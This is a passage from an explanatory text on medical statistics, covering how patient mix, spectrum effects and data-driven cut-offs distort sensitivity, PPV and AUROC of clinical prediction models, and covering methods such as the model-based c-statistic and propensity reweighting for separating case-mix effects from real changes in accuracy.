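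NPV depends in the same way on the patients below the cut-off. At a cut-off of 10%, these patients are all low-risk, so NPV is 98% in any group that includes some of them. The referred cohort includes none, because the family doctors referred exactly the patients whom the model would flag. At that cut-off the model has a sensitivity of 100% in the hospital but is useless there, because it flags every patient.

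For a calibrated model, sensitivity then follows from three quantities:

Se = share flagged × PPV / π

At the 40% cut-off, the model flags 25% of patients in both the referred and the enriched cohorts, with a PPV of 40% in each. Sensitivity is 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.175 = 57% in the referred cohort and 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.135 = 74% in the enriched cohort.

Suppose the hospital applies Bayes' rule with its own prevalence of 17.5%, but with the general population's sensitivity and specificity at the 40% cut-off. It would expect a PPV of 72%, when the true figure is 40%. The error comes from using sensitivity and specificity from a cohort with a different mix of patients. Bayes' rule gives the right answer with the hospital's own sensitivity and specificity.

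Borrowing sensitivity and specificity does work in some circumstances, such as the earlier variation in which the general population had twice as many cases in each risk group and the same non-cases. The model would flag 40 of 102 cases, so sensitivity would still be 39%, and specificity would still be 97%. PPV would rise to 40/70, or 57%, as Bayes' rule predicts. Van Amsterdam expects this pattern in diagnosis. In prognosis, he expects the predicted risks to carry over instead, but PPV can still change with the mix of patients above the cut-off.

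Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed both patterns and others that fit neither. They found that sensitivity and specificity are not generally the same across subgroups, even when the model is the best possible one for each subgroup. A difference in either measure is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the model is worse in one subgroup.

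PPV can differ between two groups even when doctors apply the same standard to both. In a hypothetical example from *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020), everyone with more than a 10% chance of having COVID-19 gets a test. The share of tests that come back positive differs between the groups if one has more people whose chance is far above 10%.

### The spectrum effect

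Besides their risk, patients with a disease can differ in how advanced it is, and those without it can differ in how closely their condition resembles it. The resulting variation in sensitivity and specificity between groups is called the spectrum effect.

Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones. Its sensitivity is then 86% in a hospital where 80% of cases are advanced, and 59% in a community where 20% are. Suppose also that the test gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy people and 20% of people with a similar disease. If people with similar diseases make up 60% of the non-cases in the hospital and 10% in the community, specificity is 87% in the hospital and 96% in the community.

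In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a study needs a broad range of patients both with and without the disease, or the test may look better than it is at ruling the disease in and out. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both looked promising at first, but later studies were disappointing.

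Researchers often call this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is a real property of tests. They explain it with a simple model. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale. Diabetes, for instance, means a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures the true value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. Sensitivity therefore depends on the proportion of cases just above the threshold, and specificity on the proportion of non-cases just below it.

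In one of two simulations, Usher-Smith and colleagues moved the whole population up or down the scale while keeping the threshold the same. When few people had the disease, most cases were only just above the threshold and most non-cases were well below it, so sensitivity was low and specificity high. As prevalence rose towards 50%, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

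In the other simulation, the population had two separate humps, one of mostly healthy people and one of mostly ill people. Few people were near the threshold, so the test made few errors. With a prevalence of 20% in both populations, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-hump population. Adjusting for prevalence could not have removed this difference.

Two humps can appear when researchers recruit cases from a hospital and healthy controls from the community, but they can also appear without such a design. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test used in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives who very probably are not. In the wider community, more of the pregnant women would be at a very early stage, so the test would miss more of them.

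They also show what this could mean for a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. About 10% of the doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat have such an infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. For the doctor's patients, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 78%. Another study, in the general population, reported 72% and 92%, which gives a PPV of 50%. A positive result would be a fairly good reason to prescribe antibiotics based on the first study, but based on the second, half of the patients who test positive would not have a bacterial infection.

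The example is hypothetical, and its figures do not quite fit the simulation they come from. Specificity in the single-hump population was 95% at a prevalence of 20%, so it should be above 95% at a prevalence of 10%, but the example uses 92%. With a specificity of 95%, the PPV would be 62%, and the gap between the studies would be smaller but still important.

The performance of real tests also varies between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 mm Hg and 3.8 in people with higher pressures. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to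 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If that held across a wide range, specificity would be 4 to 20 points lower in a clinic with a prevalence of 50% than in one with 10%.

The review cannot show that prevalence caused the change, because referral, severity and the way doctors confirm a diagnosis tend to differ along with it. But the direction of the change fits the single-hump simulation. In a targeted cohort, if referral brings in sicker patients and more people with diseases similar to the target disease, sensitivity will often go up and specificity down. A study that reports only sensitivity will then make the model look better than it did in the general population.

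### A real example from lung cancer screening

*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 5,911 CT scans from an American trial of heavy smokers. One was a version of the Brock model, a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a spot on the lung is cancer. Some screening programmes recommend another scan after three months when this probability is 6% or more.

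| Brock model, cut-off 6% | Over 61 | 61 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72% | 67% |
| Specificity | 69% | 79% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The model seems to work better in older people when judged by sensitivity alone, but better in younger people when judged by specificity or AUROC. Age is one of its predictors, so an older person gets a higher score than a younger person with the same scan, and more older people exceed the cut-off whether or not they have cancer. The difference in specificity is clear, but the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap, so the apparent advantage in older people may be due to chance.

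The cut-off also affects how large a gap in sensitivity between groups looks. Another of the models, a neural network called Venkadesh21, had a sensitivity of 69% in White participants and 39% in Black participants at a cut-off of 22.2%. At 6%, the figures were 89% and 75%. Only 28 of the scans from Black participants showed cancer, so both gaps are uncertain. Specificity was higher in Black participants at both cut-offs, which suggests that their scores were generally lower. But Gaur and colleagues could not explain the gap at 22.2% by differences in the clinical risk factors they had recorded, and they consider it a possible unfair bias.

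### When each study chooses its own cut-off

Researchers often choose the "best" cut-off for each cohort instead of using a common one. Many pick the cut-off that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats missed cases and false alarms as equally important, which is rarely true in medicine. It also implicitly makes prevalence the ideal cut-off, so the cut-off changes with prevalence.

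The three cohorts show the consequences. The Youden index is highest at the 10% cut-off in the general population (0.51, against 0.36 at 40%). In the referred and enriched cohorts it is highest at 40%. A study that used the best cut-off in each would report this:

| | General population | Referred cohort | Enriched cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen cut-off | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 57% | 74% |
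| Specificity | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| PPV | 17.5% | 40% | 40% |

PPV now appears to be more than twice as high in the hospital as in the general population, although the two have the same PPV at either cut-off. The same patient, with a 10% risk, would be flagged in the general population but not in the hospital.

Researchers would have made the same choices by taking the lowest cut-off with a specificity of at least 80%. Fixing specificity is a reasonable way to compare how well a model ranks patients, since it compares ROC curves at the same point. In the table, sensitivity follows the same order as the AUROCs. But this comparison does not show what would happen if doctors in each place acted at the same level of risk.

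The choice of cut-off can even reverse a comparison between models. At the 6% cut-off, the Brock model was more sensitive than Sybil, the third model in the study by Gaur and colleagues, both in people over 61 (72% against 61%) and in younger people (67% against 53%). Setting each model's cut-off to give 90% specificity overall raised the Brock cut-off to 16.5% and lowered its sensitivity to 40% in the older group and 37% in the younger one. Sybil's cut-off changed only slightly, to 5.8%, and its sensitivity stayed the same. Specificity was fixed only for the whole cohort, and for the Brock model it was 88% in the older group and 93% in the younger one.

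*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows what equalising specificity between groups can involve, using predictions of violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of rearrest than White defendants. Suppose a court would ideally detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The least harmful way to give both groups the same false positive rate (1 − specificity) would be to use cut-offs of 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White defendants. The predictions ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75. Making the predictions for Black defendants so much worse that their AUROC fell to 0.57 would also equalise the false positive rates, at a single cut-off, so a higher specificity can come from a worse model.

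Choosing a cut-off from the data adds another problem, because the choice partly reflects chance patterns. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) measured this effect in simulated studies drawn from a large PHQ-9 database. The best cut-off in the full database was a score of 8. When the cut-off was chosen separately in each simulated study, the average sensitivity was too high by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity was within one percentage point of the correct figure at every sample size. Targeted cohorts are often small, so this effect alone could make a model look several percentage points more sensitive in one of them.

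Researchers may then mistake the noise for a finding. In *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020) note that when a study's best cut-off differs from the standard one, researchers sometimes argue that their kind of patient needs a different cut-off. Selective publication makes this problem worse. An earlier abstract from Levis's group, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), compared published PHQ-9 results with the full data from 13 studies. Eleven studies had published results for the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six had for any other. Pooled sensitivity from the published results was close to the full-data figure at 10 but off by 5% to 15% at the other cut-offs.

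### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, researchers choose the cut-off for medical reasons before seeing the results and use it unchanged in both cohorts. The cut-off should be a probability, and the study should also report calibration. If a model predicts twice the real risk for everyone in one hospital, a 10% cut-off there flags people whose real risk is as low as 5%, so it no longer represents the same decision in both cohorts.

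The study should then give all four counts for each cohort: flagged and unflagged cases, and flagged and unflagged non-cases. Readers can use these to calculate sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV and prevalence, with confidence intervals. If space is short, the study should still report sensitivity with specificity, and PPV with NPV, because changing the cut-off usually improves one of a pair and worsens the other. Pfohl and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations when they improved a model by adding each person's subgroup as an input. Sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse, but net benefit improved.

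Van Calster and colleagues would report these pairs only alongside the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The last plot is especially useful here because it shows how many patients in each cohort are close to the cut-off. For diagnostic tests, Usher-Smith and colleagues also recommend reporting disease severity and results for subgroups.

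The groups in which a model is found to do badly can depend on the measure used. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) presents a method that searches for such groups automatically across several clinical risk models. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure mattered whether the search used calibration, sensitivity or PPV. But the method found different groups for each measure, most of them combinations of three or more characteristics.

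## How can the effect of patient mix be separated from a real change in the model's accuracy?

Case mix and accuracy can change together, and the two effects can cancel out. The perfect model from the earlier examples had an AUROC of 0.779 in the general population and 0.695 in the referred cohort, which consisted of 150 patients with a 10% risk and 50 with a 40% risk. Suppose a second hospital receives the same mix of patients as the referred cohort. Because this mix includes no low-risk patients, the AUROC would be only 0.695 if the model's probabilities were right. If researchers there instead find an AUROC of 0.799, it looks almost unchanged from the general population, even though it is 0.104 higher than the patient mix alone would produce.

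The counts explain the gap. Of the 150 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 9 had the outcome, and of the 50 with a predicted risk of 40%, 26 did. The total of 35 cases is exactly what the model predicted. The real risks, though, were 6% and 52%, which are further apart than 10% and 40%, so the patients were easier to rank. The change in AUROC has two parts:

observed change = (model-based − original) + (observed − model-based)

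0.020 = (0.695 − 0.779) + (0.799 − 0.695) = −0.084 + 0.104

The first part is the effect of case mix and the second is the real change in accuracy. The middle value, 0.695, is the model-based c-statistic. In *External validity of risk models*, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed benchmark values of this kind to distinguish a case-mix effect from coefficients (predictor weights) that are wrong for the new patients. Researchers have since added other methods, which differ in the data they need.

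### Comparing the linear predictors

The simplest check is to calculate the linear predictor for every patient in both cohorts and compare the mean and standard deviation. If the mean is higher in the new cohort, the model predicts more cases there. A larger standard deviation means that predicted risks are more spread out, which should raise the AUROC.

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) applied this check to a model for deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot in a leg vein. The model combines seven patient characteristics with the result of a D-dimer test, a blood test for clotting. They built it in one cohort and tested it in three others.

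| | Development | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Share with DVT | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership c-statistic | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

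In cohort 1 and the development cohort, the linear predictor had almost the same mean (−1.72 and −1.75) and standard deviation (1.45 and 1.47). In cohorts 2 and 3, the mean was lower and the spread wider, and the AUROC was higher in both, as expected from these differences.

The check needs individual data from the new cohort but only two numbers from the original study. Few studies publish those numbers, and Debray and colleagues urge developers to report them routinely. The standard deviation can be misleading when the linear predictor has a skewed distribution. More importantly, the comparison uses only the predictions, so it can't show whether they are accurate.

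### Can a model tell the two cohorts apart?

Two cohorts can have the same average risk and the same spread of risk but very different patients. To measure the overall difference, Debray and colleagues pool both cohorts and fit a second logistic regression, the membership model. It estimates the probability that a patient came from the development cohort, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. The membership model's c-statistic measures how different the cohorts are. A value of 0.5 means the model can't distinguish them, and a value near 1 means they hardly overlap.

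For cohort 1 the membership c-statistic was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.59), so testing the DVT model there mostly assessed reproducibility. The statistic was 0.71 for cohort 2 and 0.68 for cohort 3, so testing the model in those cohorts assessed transportability. The good AUROCs in cohorts 2 and 3 are therefore stronger evidence for the model than a good AUROC in cohort 1 would have been.

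A high membership c-statistic does not show whether the AUROC should be higher or lower in the new cohort, because the characteristic that separates the two cohorts may affect risk a great deal or barely at all. Predicted probabilities can also be inaccurate when the membership c-statistic is low. Cohort 1 closely resembled the development cohort, but its calibration intercept was −0.52, which means that the odds of DVT were only about 0.6 times what the model predicted.

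The method also needs data on individual patients from both cohorts, which researchers testing someone else's model often can't get. If the original study published the predictors' means and correlations, researchers can reconstruct an approximate version of its data, but this misses subtler differences between the cohorts. Like any regression, a membership model with many inputs can overfit and exaggerate how different the cohorts are.

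### Better ranking with probabilities that were too low

Cohort 3 came from secondary care, where patients usually arrive by referral. It had the highest AUROC of the four cohorts, but the model's predicted probabilities were too low. The calibration intercept was 0.64, which means the odds of DVT were about 1.9 times the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% therefore had an actual risk of about 17%.

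The patients' characteristics suggest how this happened. Fewer of them had the model's two strongest predictors: 52% had an abnormal D-dimer result, compared with 69% in the development cohort, and 24% had a calf swollen by at least 3 cm, compared with 43%. Multiplying the published weights by the share of patients with each characteristic gives an average linear predictor of about −2.4, well below the development cohort's −1.75. The model therefore predicted fewer clots than in the development cohort, although clots were just as common.

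Something outside the model must have raised these patients' risk. Debray and colleagues suspect that predictors missing from the model were responsible. For example, doctors may have referred patients because of signs that nobody recorded. When the researchers refitted the model in cohort 3, the constant rose from −5.02 to −4.46, which means a higher risk for a patient with none of the listed characteristics. The weight of an abnormal D-dimer result also rose, from 2.43 to 2.96, and that of calf swelling rose from 1.15 to 1.42. None of these differences, taken individually, is clearly larger than chance could produce.

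The AUROC could still rise because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. The spread of predicted risks had widened, partly because a yes-or-no predictor varies most when about half of the patients have it, and close to half had an abnormal D-dimer result. Debray and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to this wider spread. But the calibration slope of 1.12 (standard error 0.06) is weak evidence that the predictors were also somewhat more informative in secondary care, in which case part of the gain was real. The paper doesn't report a model-based c-statistic, which would have shown how large that part was.

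### The model-based c-statistic

To calculate the model-based c-statistic, researchers replace each patient's outcome with the model's predicted probability. An early method was simulation. A computer draws an outcome for each patient at random, using the predicted risk, calculates the AUROC from these invented outcomes, and repeats this at least 100 times. van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, derived a formula that gives the same answer directly:

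model-based c = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) h(i, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

This is the earlier formula for a calibrated model's AUROC, applied to pairs of individual patients rather than to risk groups. As before, h is 1 if pᵢ is the higher risk, ½ if the two risks are equal, and 0 if pᵢ is the lower risk.

A hospital can use the model's equation and its own patients' data to calculate what AUROC to expect. The calculation doesn't use outcomes, so the hospital can do it before anyone knows which patients will fall ill.

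For example, one model uses age, pupil reactions and a motor score (how well the patient can move in response to commands or pain) to predict death, a vegetative state or severe disability six months after traumatic brain injury. Researchers built it with 1,118 patients from an international drug trial and tested it in 1,041 patients from a North American trial of the same drug. *Heterogeneity in Prediction Research* (van Klaveren, 2017) reports that the AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.779. The model-based AUROC in the North American trial was 0.767, so the wider mix of patients accounts for 0.018 of the 0.030 gain. The other 0.012 may be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the observed AUROC, 0.750 to 0.808, includes 0.767.

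Researchers can also calculate a calibrated version. They first estimate the calibration intercept and slope in the new cohort, use them to correct every linear predictor, and then apply the same formula. The difference between the two versions reflects how much weaker or stronger the predictor effects are overall in the new cohort. In the brain injury example, the slope was 1.02 and the calibrated value was 0.774, so the overall effects had changed little.

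A second example from van Klaveren showed the opposite pattern. SYNTAX Score II predicts death within four years of bypass surgery or stenting for coronary artery disease. When researchers tested it in 3,986 patients from a Japanese registry, the linear predictor was more spread out than in the original trial, so the Japanese patients should have been easier to rank, and the model-based value rose from 0.707 to 0.719. But the calibration slope was only 0.785 and the calibrated value was 0.684, which means the model ranked them less well.

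*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for predicting death after brain injury, built in 19 European centres of the CRASH trial and tested in 36 centres elsewhere. The expected AUROC was 0.85 in the European centres. Case mix alone would have lowered it to 0.83 in the other centres, and correcting the model's intercept and slope lowered it further to 0.78, so most of the drop was a real loss of accuracy.

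### One model in fourteen new cohorts

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* compares these measures on a larger scale. The researchers built a model with the same three predictors to forecast death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 at development and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies of brain injury. The table shows five of those studies.

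| Cohort | Observed AUROC | Model-based c-statistic | AUROC after refitting | Spread of linear predictor relative to development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCDB | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.38 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

TCDB and APOE look alike if judged only by their observed AUROCs, which are both far above 0.71. In TCDB, the linear predictor was 56% more spread out than at development, and the model-based AUROC was 0.80. Case mix therefore explains nearly all of the gain in TCDB, and the model was hardly any better for these patients than for the original ones.

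The patients in APOE were only slightly more varied than those at development, and case mix would have raised the AUROC to just 0.73. It does not explain the remaining 0.12. Inverting the formula Φ(s/√2) suggests that the predictors, taken together, were roughly 1.7 times as strongly related to death in APOE as the model's weights imply. That would be a real improvement in ranking, but it would also make the predicted probabilities too moderate, too high for the patients at lowest risk and too low for those at highest risk. The published comparison gives no confidence intervals for the 14 cohorts, so chance may account for some of the gap.

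A small change in AUROC can hide a real loss of accuracy. In HIT II, the AUROC was 0.69, close to the original 0.71, but it should have risen to 0.77 because the patients varied more than those at development. The AUROC in SLIN was almost the same as in HIT II, but there it fell because the patients were more alike, not because the model ranked them worse.

There is no agreed threshold for how large a gap between the observed and model-based values must be to matter. The gap was 0.02 in both the TCDB and PEG cohorts, though in opposite directions. The study lists TCDB among the cohorts in which incorrect coefficients had a substantial influence, but attributes the result in PEG to case mix.

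### When the AUROC does not change at all

The same paper includes a simulation in which the AUROC stays the same while the predictor becomes weaker. The model has one predictor. In the development population, the predictor has a standard deviation of 1, and each unit adds 3 to the log-odds of the outcome. In the new population, the patients are more varied, with a standard deviation of 1.5, but each unit adds only 2.

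The two changes cancel because the standard deviation of the true log-odds is 3 in both populations (1 × 3 in the first and 1.5 × 2 in the second). Patients are therefore equally easy to rank, and the median AUROC is 0.92 in both. But the model still gives the predictor a weight of 3, so in the second population its linear predictor has a standard deviation of 4.5 and the model-based c-statistic is 0.96. The weaker effect can be detected from the gap between 0.92 and 0.96, or from the calibration slope, which should be about 2/3.

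A permutation test that other researchers proposed for this purpose misses the problem. The test shuffles patients between the development and validation cohorts 1,000 times, each time rebuilding the model in one shuffled group and testing it in the other. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a lower AUROC than the observed one. In the simulation, the test raised an alarm in only 1% to 3% of samples. When the predictor kept its full effect and the new patients were just more alike, the model was still correct, but the median AUROC fell to 0.88 and the test raised an alarm in up to 39% of samples.

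The test is even less useful when a model appears to do better in a targeted cohort. An unusually high AUROC exceeds those from almost all the shuffles, so the p-value is close to 1. The p-value for APOE was 1.00, the same as for TCDB.

### Refitting the model

If the observed AUROC differs from the model-based value, researchers can re-estimate the model's predictor weights in the new cohort and recalculate the AUROC. The refitted AUROC is roughly the best that a model of this form could achieve with these predictors in these patients. If it is well above the observed AUROC, the original model gives some predictors too much weight relative to others.

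In HIT II, refitting the weights raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, about halfway to the expected 0.77. The rest of the gap remained because the three predictors together carried less information about who would die. In APOE, refitting did not change the AUROC because the original weights were in about the right proportion to each other, although all of them were too small.

APOE also shows that refitting cannot detect a change that multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, because the order of patients, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. In the simulation with one predictor, the observed and refitted values were equal by definition, even though the true effect had fallen by a third. The refitted value should therefore be interpreted alongside the model-based value.

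Refitting the model also requires enough observed outcomes. In a small cohort, overfitting makes the refitted AUROC too high, and researchers may attribute the gap to faults in the original model unless they correct the refitted value by bootstrapping.

### Reweighting one cohort to resemble the other

The model-based value is the AUROC expected in the new cohort. Reweighting instead estimates what the AUROC would be if the new cohort had the same mix of patients as the original one.

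In the three-cohort example, the general population had 800 low-risk, 150 medium-risk and 50 high-risk patients, while the enriched cohort had 100, 50 and 50. If we count each low-risk patient in the enriched cohort eight times, each medium-risk patient three times and each high-risk patient once, the cohort has the same mix as the general population. Its AUROC then falls from 0.826 to 0.779, the same as in the general population. We should expect this, because the model was equally accurate in both.

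Real patients don't come in three neat groups, so researchers get the weights from a membership model. Debray, in *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, gives each patient in the validation cohort the weight

w = P(development cohort | patient's data) / P(validation cohort | patient's data)

A patient who looks like a typical member of the development cohort counts for more, and one who would have been unusual there counts for less. Each pair of a case i and a non-case q then counts in proportion to the product of their weights:

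weighted AUROC = Σ wᵢ w_q h(i, q) / Σ wᵢ w_q

If the weighted AUROC matches the original, case mix explains the change. If a difference remains, the predictors probably work differently in the new cohort.

Debray's formula for the membership model includes the outcome as well as the predictors. If the model were flexible enough to capture how the outcome depends on the predictors, weighting by it would make the validation cohort match the development cohort in both, removing any real difference in accuracy along with the difference in case mix. Weights that use the predictors alone avoid this.

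Reweighting the targeted cohort to resemble the general population also fails when the cohort lacks some kinds of patients. The referred cohort has no low-risk patients, so no weight can make it represent 800 of them. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of appearing in both cohorts. Targeted cohorts often violate it because their entry criteria exclude certain patients. Researchers can still reweight the general population to resemble the targeted cohort, giving the excluded kinds of patients a weight of zero.

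Even with some overlap, large weights make the result unstable. Only about two of the 100 low-risk patients in the enriched cohort would have the outcome, and with a weight of eight they would count as 16 cases. One more or one fewer low-risk patient with the outcome would noticeably change the AUROC.

*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) tested the approach with eight DVT models in 12 datasets. Reweighting made the AUROCs more alike across the datasets, so case mix accounted for part of the variation. In simulations, the method gave unbiased results only when the membership model allowed for curved relationships and the cohorts overlapped sufficiently. In early results from Debray's slides, case mix accounted for most of the variation for a model that used only the D-dimer result, but not for models with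 two or more predictors.

### The model-based ROC curve

An AUROC can hide differences at the cut-off that doctors use. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, extend the model-based c-statistic to the whole curve. They treat a patient with a predicted risk of 40% as 0.4 of a case and 0.6 of a non-case. Adding up these fractions above each cut-off gives the sensitivity and specificity that the model would have if its probabilities were right:

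expected sensitivity = Σ p for flagged patients / Σ p for all patients

expected specificity = Σ (1 − p) for unflagged patients / Σ (1 − p) for all patients

The area under this curve is the model-based c-statistic.

At the second hospital in the opening example, a cut-off of 40% flags 50 patients. Their predicted risks add up to 20 of the 35 expected cases, so the expected sensitivity is 57%, and the expected specificity is 82%. The observed sensitivity is 74% (26/35) and the observed specificity is 85% (141/165), both higher than expected from case mix. Comparing observed and expected figures in this way separates a spectrum effect from a change in accuracy at the cut-off doctors use to make decisions.

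Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated model that has an AUROC of 0.740 at development. Halving the standard deviation of its single predictor lowers the AUROC to 0.641, and the observed and model-based curves both move but still coincide. Halving the predictor's effect instead also lowers the AUROC to 0.641, but only the observed curve moves, which leaves a gap between the two. Making both changes lowers the AUROC to 0.584, and the observed curve moves down further than the model-based curve.

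They also tested two models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, one predicting any flare-up within six months and the other only severe ones. They built both with 1,074 patients from one trial and tested them in 832 from another. For any flare-up, the model-based curve in the second trial stayed close to the original curve, but the observed curve was lower. Case mix had hardly changed, so the drop in the observed curve came from poor calibration. For severe flare-ups, all three curves roughly agreed.

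Matching curves do not prove that the probabilities are right. In the simulations, multiplying everyone's odds by the same number left the two curves almost identical. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that the model is calibrated if the curves match and the average predicted risk equals the share of patients with the outcome. They combine both conditions in one statistical test.

The second condition matters in practice. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 at development and 0.718 in 100 patients elsewhere, and the calibration slope was close to 1. But the calibration intercept was −1.043, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 26%.

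### How much does case mix explain in practice?

Researchers used the model-based c-statistic in 28 validations of published models for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). They tested 23 models on patient data from five large trials. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the original studies and 0.70 in the trials, and the median model-based value was 0.71. Trials have strict entry criteria, so their patients are more alike, and this similarity seems to explain most of the fall.

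Some models may have done better than expected and others worse, though, with the differences offsetting each other in the medians. The predicted probabilities were also much less reliable than the ranking. The median calibration slope was 0.84, and the typical error in predicted risk was 40% of the average risk. Models like these would need recalibration before use, even though they ranked patients about as well as could be expected.

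A larger study found a smaller role for case mix. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports 158 validations of 108 cardiovascular models for acute coronary syndrome, heart failure and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. The researchers measured the loss in AUROC as a share of the amount by which the model's AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Similarity to the original patients | Median loss compared with original AUROC | Median loss compared with model-based value |
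|---|---|---|
| Related | 30% | 11% |
| Distantly related | 55% | 33% |

The last column would be close to zero if case mix explained all of the loss in accuracy. Case mix explains much of the loss in related cohorts, but a large real loss remains in distantly related ones. A targeted cohort may be related or distantly related, so the result for acute coronary syndrome shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

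### Differences that nobody measured

All of these methods can account only for differences in variables that the dataset records. Suppose some of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a symptom that the model doesn't include and nobody recorded. One in five has the symptom and a true risk of 30%, while the others have a true risk of 5%, which makes 10% on average. If a clinic accepts only those with the symptom, the model still predicts 10%, but about 30% fall ill. The linear predictors and the model-based value are unchanged, so the difference looks like a change in the model's accuracy even though it comes from a change in case mix.

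Researchers can sometimes find such differences by comparing the two studies' entry criteria and referral routes. It may also help to add recorded variables that the risk model doesn't use to the membership model. Neither step replaces clinical knowledge of why patients ended up in the cohort.

The model-based value also assumes that the predicted probabilities are correct. An overfitted model gives predictions that are too extreme, so its linear predictor is too spread out and the model-based value is too high. The observed AUROC is then below this value in almost any new cohort, and researchers may blame the new patients for a fault in the model. If a model's predictions are instead too close to the average risk, its AUROC will exceed the model-based value even in patients like the original ones. In a targeted group, researchers could mistake this for a real gain in accuracy. They could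 detect either problem by calculating both values in new patients from the original setting as well as in the targeted cohort.

Differences in measurement cause similar confusion. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) found in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction models* that measuring predictors differently in two settings can harm both calibration and discrimination. In the ovarian cancer study, for example, specialists at the oncology centres may have read scans with less random error than doctors elsewhere. The same scan features would then be more closely related to cancer, and the observed AUROC would exceed the model-based value. The gain would be real for patients at those centres, but it would come from the specialists' reading of the scans, so the same women might not benefit at another hospital.

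## How does selecting patients by outcome or by testing distort accuracy?

Some studies select patients by their outcome, and others include only patients whose outcome was checked. Either choice can change a model's apparent accuracy even though the model and its target population stay the same.

Selecting patients by outcome makes the AUROC misleading when the chosen cases differ from other cases, or the chosen non-cases differ from other non-cases. If researchers instead take all the cases in a population and a random sample of its non-cases, only the prevalence changes. The expected AUROC, sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, while PPV and calibration change, as in the earlier example with twice as many cases.

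### Clear cases and healthy controls

Many early studies of a test compare patients who have obvious disease with healthy volunteers. The table uses the test from the earlier example of the spectrum effect, which often missed early cases and gave more false alarms in people with a similar disease than in healthy people. The diagnostic odds ratio in the last column is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it.

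| Patients in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the community | 59% | 96% | 36 |
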